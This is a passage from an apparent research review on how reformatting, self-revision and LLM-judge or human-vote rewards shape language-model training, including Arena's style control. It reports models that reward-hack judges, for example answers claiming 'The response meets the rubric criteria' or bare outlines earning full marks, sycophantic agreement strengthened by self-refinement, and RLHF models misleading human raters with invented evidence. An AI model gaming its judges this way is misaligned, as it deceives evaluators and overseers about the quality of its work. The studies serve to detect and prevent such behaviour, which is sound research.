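| Training solutions | Average length (tokens) | LLaMA-2-13B accuracy | Mistral-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.8% | 61.3% |
| With added explanations | 342 | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| Reformatted | 328 | 56.6% | 68.2% |

The gain of nearly 10 points for LLaMA is too large to dismiss, and length alone doesn't explain it, because the solutions with added explanations were even longer. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower figures for Mistral, 57.6 percent before reformatting and 62.5 after, but this is still a clear gain of 4.9 points.

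However, the rewriting changed more than the layout. The reformatted solutions were two and a half times as long as the originals, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have added text. The researchers also generated two rewrites of each answer and kept the longer one. A numbered solution may spell out steps that the original skipped. Learning to write out these intermediate results can help a model reach the right answer, because it can build on what it has already written. In that sense, the new format changes the reasoning as well as the presentation.

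This makes the result compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' findings. Fine-tuning can teach a form of answer, which helps if the form is good and the model can work out the solution from the question, but not if the model needs a fact it never learned.

For general requests, the effect was more like a change of style. The researchers replaced some of the answers in a dataset of 52,000 with reformatted versions. Replacing 5 percent of the data produced 67 percent of the improvement in automated quality scores that the full set of rewrites produced. The researchers take this as a sign that a model needs little data to learn style and format. In separate comparisons of readability, people judged more pairs to be ties than GPT-4 did. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 gave too much weight to surface format.

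Neither these studies nor the more recent ones on self-refined answers and correctness rewards isolate style. An experiment could do so by having a reviser rewrite the same drafts in two ways. One set of rewrites would correct errors without changing length, layout or tone. The other would improve the presentation without changing any claim or reasoning step. Researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set, then score both copies with a judge and an answer key. *Reformatted Alignment* comes closest to the presentation-only rewrites, but its rewrites were much longer. The comparison between revisions and fresh answers by GPT-4 Turbo varies the number of differences within a pair, but not whether they are in style or substance.

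### Self-refined answers without a check

A model can also learn from its own revisions. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this method, called self-refinement, and six others on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. In self-refinement, each model wrote a draft, was told to review it and provide an improved version, and then trained on the new version without anyone checking whether it was better.

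Self-refinement reduced reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, in 80 percent of runs. In about three quarters of runs, it reduced emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice. But all seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

The sycophancy test has clear right answers. A user might write that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and ask whether that is correct. The right answer is 6, but a sycophantic model says yes. If the model agrees with the user in both the draft and the revision, training on the revision strengthens the mistake. Africa and Mani argue more generally that training a model to be consistent suppresses faults that appear only sometimes and reinforces stable ones.

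Further tests showed that training on the models' own outputs, without selecting among them, accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults, so the benefits did not necessarily come from refinement. Selection and refinement did contribute to the increase in sycophancy. The percentages of runs show only the direction of the effect, and models built to misbehave may respond differently from ordinary ones. The experiment did not measure changes in length, formatting or general accuracy.

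### Revisers rewarded for correct answers

When the correct answer is available, developers can discard failed revisions before training. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Distillation Zero*, which trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on mathematics and programming. Each model revised its own solutions. If its first solution was wrong, the researchers told it so in the prompt and had it start over. If the solution was right, the model rephrased it. The researchers then fine-tuned on 6,000 revisions, all of which reached the correct answer. The training text included the failed first attempts, so the models could learn to notice and correct a mistake partway through an answer.

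A second phase used the reviser's knowledge without having it write anything. For a question $x$, the model being trained wrote an answer $y$, and a program checked it. A frozen copy of the model from the end of the first phase then received the question, the full answer and a prompt $P_r$ that depended on whether the answer was right. At each position $t$ in the answer, training reduced the difference between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

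$$\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{reviser}}(\cdot \mid x, y, P_r, y_{<t})\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. In wrong answers, the largest differences were concentrated in a small share of the tokens. In the example the researchers show, these tokens included those of the faulty argument. Token-level differences give the model more precise guidance than a preference pair does.

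The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct first answers | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct revisions (first phase) | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

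These gains were measured with known answers and program tests, so judges' preferences can't explain them. Padding can't explain them either. Answers became much longer in the first phase, as the models wrote out their self-corrections, but the second phase cut their length by about half while accuracy kept rising. For Qwen, the final answers were shorter than those from any competing training method.

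The correctness check covers only the result, so it would not remove headings that a reviser habitually added to correct solutions. He and colleagues did not measure such habits, and they leave tasks without checkable answers to future work.

A good reviser also has to recognize when an answer needs no correction. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, found that two open models often gave way to an opposing answer, whether it was right or wrong. Each model answered 327 questions and was then shown an opposing answer to each. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the correct answer only 53 percent of the time, and Gemma-2 9B only 25 percent. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the figures were 84 and 93 percent. Ordinary training for accuracy improved the models' first answers but did not fix this tendency.

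The researchers therefore trained each model to argue with itself. It answered a question, wrote a case against its answer, ruled on whether the opposing answer was correct, and then gave a final answer. Leaving out small penalties for formatting errors, the reward was

$$R = \beta c_S + 0.4\,c_v + c_T - 0.5\,(\text{cap} + \text{stub}).$$

The term $c_T$ equals 1 if the first answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $c_v$ and $c_S$ are defined the same way for the ruling and the final answer. The term "cap" equals 1 if the model abandons a correct first answer for a wrong one, and "stub" equals 1 if its first answer is wrong and it does not accept a correct objection. The factor $\beta$ is 2 if the first answer and the opposing one are both wrong, and 1 otherwise.

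If the first answer is right and the objection wrong, the model scores 2.4 for keeping its answer and 0.5 for switching. If the first answer is wrong and the objection right, it scores 1.4 for switching and −0.5 for keeping its answer. The right choice scores 1.9 points more than the wrong one in both cases, so the model can't do well by always switching or always keeping its answer.

When eleven leading models challenged their answers, Qwen trained this way abandoned correct answers 25 percentage points less often than versions with ordinary training, and Gemma 36 points less often. Their first answers were no less accurate. This kind of training might prevent some of the damage that Kumar and colleagues saw when they told Llama, without giving a reason, to revise correct solutions. But Abbasloo and Cheng tested how models respond to an opposing answer, which a stylistic critique usually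 doesn't offer. Their reward also requires a reference answer for every question.

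## Training against a judge's score

In revision training, a judge at most chooses among texts a reviser has already written. The judge has a larger role in reinforcement learning, because its score is the reward. The model answers a prompt several times, the judge scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

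In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, give the weight of answer $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get weights of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training favors the first and discourages the last. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give exactly the same weights. If four answers to the coat question are equally wrong, a slight preference for bold text can therefore affect training as much as a large difference in correctness would.

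Both kinds of training can build a judge's mistakes into the model's parameters. But reinforcement learning usually has no reviser, so the model can't pick up a reviser's habits or learn from a stronger model's corrections. It also lets the model try many variations on the judge, which isn't possible when a pipeline trains once on a fixed set of rewrites, as Anthropic's critique-and-revise stage did. Refine-n-Judge is closer to reinforcement learning because it makes repeated comparisons. Experiments with judge rewards therefore probably overstate the effect of training on a single batch of rewrites.

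### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts. In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K. The same model judged each answer without being shown the correct answer to the problem. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same problem and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Each run had two such rounds. The pairs resemble those in revision training, except that the preferred answer is a separate attempt rather than a rewrite.

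A hidden check compared the model's final answers on 1,319 new problems with the correct answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 percent over training, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. The judge accepted about 96 percent of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65 to 91 percent, so by the end its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

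In a control experiment, Zhou used the same data and the same algorithm, DPO, but rewarded answers for matching the known solution. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than from DPO.

The control also shows that the model could have learned little, since even a perfect reward raised its accuracy by only 3 points. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, by switching off its thinking mode and requiring replies in a fixed data format. When allowed to reason, the same model solved 84 percent of a related set of problems. The flat accuracy under the judge's reward is therefore poor evidence that a judge stops a model from learning. As with the weak reviser in the linear model, the judge had to select mostly on things other than correctness.

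After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before. They were cleanly structured but contained arithmetic mistakes. This counts against a purely stylistic account, in which a model learns to please a judge by padding or decorating its answers. Presentation may still have helped the wrong answers pass, since Zhou did not test the same mistake in different wordings.

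Length changed in the opposite direction when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B. In three of five runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14 percent to between 40 and 44 percent. The other two runs, which differed only in their random seed, showed no inflation.

### How large the gap can get

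The possible gap between a judge's pass rate and the truth depends on how often the model is wrong. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate $p$ is made up of the correct answers it accepts and the wrong ones it accepts:

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a.$$

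The inequality holds because $f$ can't be greater than 1 and $m$ can't be negative. The gap can be up to 80 points for a model that is right 20 percent of the time, and up to 10 points for one that is right 90 percent of the time.

The bound holds for any judge, because no pass rate can exceed 100 percent, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It could fail only if it used the model's accuracy from before training and training then made the model less accurate. The bound is more useful for identifying where a bad judge can do the most damage.

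| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| 8B model, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| 4B model, mathematics, with reasoning | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89% | 11 | −4 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54 percent of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because the model gave few wrong answers. The same judge would be much less reliable on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are often the ones developers most want the model to learn.

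### Why adding judges did not help

Zhou also tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that passed an answer only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44 percent of the original model's wrong answers and 65 percent of the trained model's, although training had used only the Qwen judge. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41 to 73 percent. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85 percent instead of 56.

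A panel of judges can accept the same wrong answers if its members rely on the same signs of plausibility. In a hypothetical example, half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of the plausible ones and 30 percent of the others. Each judge then accepts 60 percent of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 22 percent of the time. Because they all favor plausible answers, they do so 38 percent of the time. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, this rises to 73 percent.

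Shared errors explain only part of Zhou's result. In the run with the most detailed figures, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. The main problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own. Zhou proves that no voting rule can prevent this if making an answer more plausible always makes every judge more likely to accept it, but that assumption fails if even one judge does the arithmetic.

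### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen judge solved 93 percent of the problems when it worked on them itself, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. When told to recompute the solution before scoring, it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test, the judge accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of correct ones.

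A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong, which was 7 percent here. The judge told to recompute had a false-positive rate ten times this limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its own solution.

The method also prevented inflation during training. When the judge providing the reward solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy hardly changed, as in the control with known solutions.

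Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. The method also requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs instead of training on their scores. Answering first reduced the gap between verdicts and test results from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. For an essay or medical advice, there is no single answer for the judge to match.

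### Planting a preference for style

It is hard to tell from such experiments which features a judge favors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by introducing the bias themselves. One judge graded answers against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if an answer had a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed output format. In the linear model, this bonus is a term $bT$ with a known $b$.

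The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bonus, once on general instructions and once on medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the rewarded feature, while its rubric score, excluding the bonus, leveled off or fell. The exceptions were the general run that rewarded blessings and the medical run that rewarded the fixed format. The researchers suggest that the model rarely produced these features on its own, so training had little to reinforce.

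The model exploited some bonuses much sooner than others. It began to exploit the bonus for blessings after 68 steps on medical questions, but took more than 450 steps to exploit the bonus for self-praise in either setting. The features it found early tended to appear in good answers at the start of training, so the ordinary reward was already reinforcing them. By this logic, a model would easily find a judge's preference for headings, since good answers often have them.

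The table shows results on two tests of these skills. A dash means the model did not learn the feature in that setting.

| Reward | Instruction following (IFBench) | Medical questions (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric alone | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric and certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Rubric and self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Rubric and fixed format | 27.3 | – |
| Rubric and blessings | – | 43.2 |

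Every planted bias reduced how much skill the model gained from training. On medical questions, two of the three biased models still did slightly better than the untrained one.

A final test with an LLM judge might have missed the damage. Among the models trained on general instructions, the one that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, and the one trained on the rubric alone scored 8.5. But on IFBench, which checks compliance with explicit requirements, the model that had learned self-praise scored almost 10 points lower than the other.

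The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. Natural preferences may be weaker and take longer to exploit, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a weak preference if nothing else distinguishes the answers.

### Weak and strong judges with a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the biases that judges already have. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the share of the rubric's weight that a judge considered satisfied. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

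Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit, and asked how many the panel rejected. With $w_k$ as the weight of criterion $k$, the exploitation rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

where $N_k$ is 1 if the judge gives credit now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $U_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. For example, if a model gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the second, the rate is 30 percent.

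| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate covers only new credit, so it can rise when real improvements become rarer, even if false credit does not become more common. But with the weak judge, the panel's scores also stopped improving while the training judge's kept rising. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as giving credit for half of a two-part requirement, for a statement the answer only implied, or for text on the right topic that did not make the required claim.

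Training with the weak judge still improved the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. The score rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent after 200 steps, then slipped to 27.7 percent by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6 percent. GPT-4.1 graded these answers, so this is not a ground-truth check.

The researchers also found a sign of when to stop training that doesn't require an outside judge. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The panel's scores rose as this difference shrank (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). In the runs with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

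### What the rubrics left out

A strong judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits part of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. The panel also rated several qualities separately, from 1 to 7.

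| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers trace the conflict to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require the presence of something, such as a list of three symptoms, made up 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that require the absence of errors or unwanted content made up 8.6 percent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly. The largest gain, from 26 to 60 percent, was on criteria that require a safety disclaimer, which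 a model can often meet with a stock sentence.

Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Without the rubric, LLM judges penalized length heavily, in line with their instructions to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. With the rubric, the same models rewarded the longer answers, because a longer answer is more likely to contain the required items. The judges in this experiment therefore did not favor length for its own sake. Much of the added text was also substantive, consisting of further medical claims, some true and some false.

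The fall in factual correctness is partly due to how the judges measured it. Their scale counted mistakes, with a score of 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four, so an answer with twice as many claims could lose points even if the same share of them were true. When the researchers tracked individual questions through training, answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not correlate with the number of criteria met. A patient may still be worse off with five false statements than with two.

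No human took part in the final comparison. The researchers had checked the panel against medical and science experts on single rubric criteria, but not on choosing the better of two whole answers. They also trained only one model in each setting. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41, so the size of the decline depends on the questions. The evidence that the two ways of judging conflict is stronger than the evidence that the training made answers worse.

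### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

An answer can also earn credit by asserting that it meets the criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this in a small Qwen2.5 model. The model first learned to reproduce answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps on science questions, a search for phrases typical of such assertions flagged 75.2 percent of its answers.

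One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The answer described a derivation without giving it, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer, which included formulas, scored 0.648.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, instructing it to ignore such claims and quote the text that earned each point. The average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently detect that content was missing when instructed to look for it.

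The small model may have learned the habit during fine-tuning. The larger model was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but its answers may still have included claims of compliance along with real content. The small model could then have copied these claims, and reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit because it raised the score. A revision pipeline runs the same risk if its reviser knows the criteria and a later stage trains against them. In a second run, the larger model's instructions did not mention maximizing a score, but the small model learned a different trick. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote an outline with notes such as "Provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave the outline 30 points out of 30.

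The researchers compared this approach with one in which the larger model supplied token probabilities for the small model's own text, much as in the second phase of He and colleagues' method. After reinforcement learning, only 1.7 percent of these answers contained the telltale phrases, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.894 to 0.889. But the stricter judge regraded only the flagged answers, so the average could hardly have changed. When GPT-4o mini strictly graded every answer to new science questions, the token-probability approach still scored higher, but by only 1 to 5 points.

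Walsh and Ivan found that adding a sentence naming the skill being tested did not raise scores. But training can produce wording that raises scores even if the phrases a researcher thinks of do not. Yang and colleagues drop random criteria from the reward at each step to make fixed templates less effective.

### Longer answers under a GPT-5 judge

A stronger judge does not remove the pressure toward longer answers. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a mix of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. In one set of runs, GPT-5 scored every answer. In another, an automated system chose a suitable reward for each question, such as program tests or a check of the numerical answer.

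| Reward | Llama, average answer length | Qwen, average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| Rewards chosen for each question | 142 | 986 |

The researchers write that training with the GPT-5 judge produced answers 30 percent longer than training with partly rule-based rewards, but the difference calculated from their averages is 43 percent for Llama and 48 percent for Qwen. They don't say how much of the extra text was padding.

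The longer answers were often more accurate too. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen improved on all six mathematics and programming tests. Llama gained 11 points on GSM8K but lost 7 on a harder mathematics test, and it gained 4 points on one programming test and lost 4 on another. These scores depend heavily on answer format. Qwen's GSM8K score fell to zero with three other reward models because it learned to put the final answer in a box, as another test required, instead of after the marker that GSM8K uses.

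### Misleading human evaluators

Answers that training has shaped to win approval can mislead people as well as LLM judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. The reward came from a model of human judgments. They trained a second model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest available tests, which resembled the tests people wrote when checking code.

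The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to decide whether answers were right. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions, from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, and by 18.3 points on the programs. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which questions it failed.

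According to the evaluators' comments, the trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Its faulty programs were harder to read and still passed the tests the evaluators wrote. As in Zhou's experiment, most of these changes go beyond tone or layout; a fabricated quotation, for example, is a false claim.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many to read carefully in three minutes, and the known answers came from people with no time limit. The models are also several generations old. Still, blind human ratings are a weak ground-truth check if the raters can't verify what they read. In one version of the reading experiment, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. Approval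 rose by 9.4 points with almost no gain in correctness.

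## Evidence from public leaderboards and products in use

Wen and colleagues turned votes from Chatbot Arena into a reward. On this website, users vote between two models' answers before learning which models wrote them. The site, which Arena traces back to a PhD research project at UC Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. By February 2026, it had collected more than 5 million votes. They show what people choose when they ask their own questions, on a scale that no experiment has matched. But the answers can differ in substance as well as style, so researchers have to separate the two statistically.

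### How style control works

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes with a regression, which gives each language model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ in place of an answer's reward. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the group behind the leaderboard, added differences in style to this regression:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big).$$

The features $f$ are an answer's length in tokens and the number of headers, bold passages and lists it contains. The term $z_f$ is the relative difference $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and $\gamma_f$ is its weight in the regression. Because the difference is relative, 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

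Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its votes against model B with answers that are one standard deviation longer. Without style control, A's lead in strength is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. On the usual rating scale, where a difference of 1 equals 174 points, that is a lead of 70 points. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, which leaves A with a lead of 0.16, or 27 points. A's predicted share of the votes if the answers were equally long is therefore 54 percent.

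If A and B were the only models and A's answers were always longer by the same amount, no regression could separate voters' preference for the model from their preference for length. The estimate therefore depends on the difference in length varying from prompt to prompt. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may also have better content, so style control, like other length corrections, can discount real quality along with padding.

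Formatting had much smaller weights than length, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the weight for lists includes some of the effect of length.

### Changes in rank and the experimental Llama 4

These are some of the changes in rank from 2024, when LMSYS controlled for length and formatting together. Models can share a rank.

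| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, lost the most. This matched many users' impression that GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Claude too low, but their impression doesn't prove that the rankings were wrong.

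In April 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, added emojis and tone to the controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the models' tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64 percent of the time against neutral ones and 78 percent against negative ones. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, possibly because some users had asked the model to insult them. With the new controls, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

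The experimental Llama 4 had already caused a dispute. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results, changed its policies for developers, and arranged to test the publicly available version separately.

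This is close to a real case of a model optimized for its judges, who were human voters. The model's drop in rank under style control suggests that tone and emojis contributed to its original rank. But style control lowers the rank of any model that uses rewarded features heavily, whether or not its answers are accurate. The case also does not test revision directly, since a developer can optimize for human preference by reinforcement learning without any rewrites.

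### How Arena treats style and accuracy now

By April 2026, Arena was publishing its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking switched to the standard Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases, which it had found in votes from conversations that began with a single model. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. The second bias could come from familiarity with that company's style or from answers that fit the earlier conversation better.

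In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact checks, which have a default weight of 25 percent. A system extracts claims that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison. Arena had checked more than 2 million claims by then, and 87 percent of those in ordinary text conversations were true.

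Votes and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Human preference scores rose over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models also improved steadily in accuracy. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's flagship models had barely changed for a year. Approval could rise without accuracy if training had mainly improved style, but also if models had become better at reasoning, programming or following instructions, which a count of true claims largely misses.

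Padding can also improve the fact-check score, because the score is an average. An answer with four claims, one of them false, averages about 75 percent. Adding four obvious truths raises this to about 88 percent without correcting the error. But unlike style control, the method doesn't penalize a well-organized answer for its headings.

### Votes on other platforms

Scale AI collects votes in its own chat application, where users compare the model they are talking to with another chosen at random. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20 percent of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent of the time. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat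 rose from second to first.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the regression could explain the pattern. The same doubt applies to the effects of bold text and length, even though they seem more plausible.

The most detailed analysis comes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,113 French-language comparisons among 116 models, excluding ties. They used only the text on the screen when the user voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant, except in the first column, which does not report significance.

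| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7%* |
| Emojis | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8%* | 2.4% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 comparisons with all the necessary measurements. On this smaller set, the increase in odds associated with more bold text fell from 20.4 percent to 11 percent after Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language. The remaining effect is modest. If two answers would otherwise each win half the time, the one with more bold text would win 52.6 percent of the time.

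Length raised the odds by 8.3 percent, and varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8 percent. The researchers measured variety as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, which hardly depends on an answer's total length. This share may reflect the technical terms a topic needs as well as elegant writing, so even the vocabulary result is not clearly an effect of style.

Adding length and language to the regression raised the share of votes it classified correctly from 63.5 to only 64.2 percent. The regression was fitted to these same votes, so the gain on new votes could be even smaller. Yet the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Ratings can be so close that a small correction changes many ranks. On the live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

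If style were only a distraction, removing its influence should bring a ranking closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and covered 38 of the models. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six narrower benchmarks. None of these differences was statistically clear, and the index did not include GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium. The results therefore don't show that the adjustment made the ranking worse, but they also don't support the idea that it reveals the better models.

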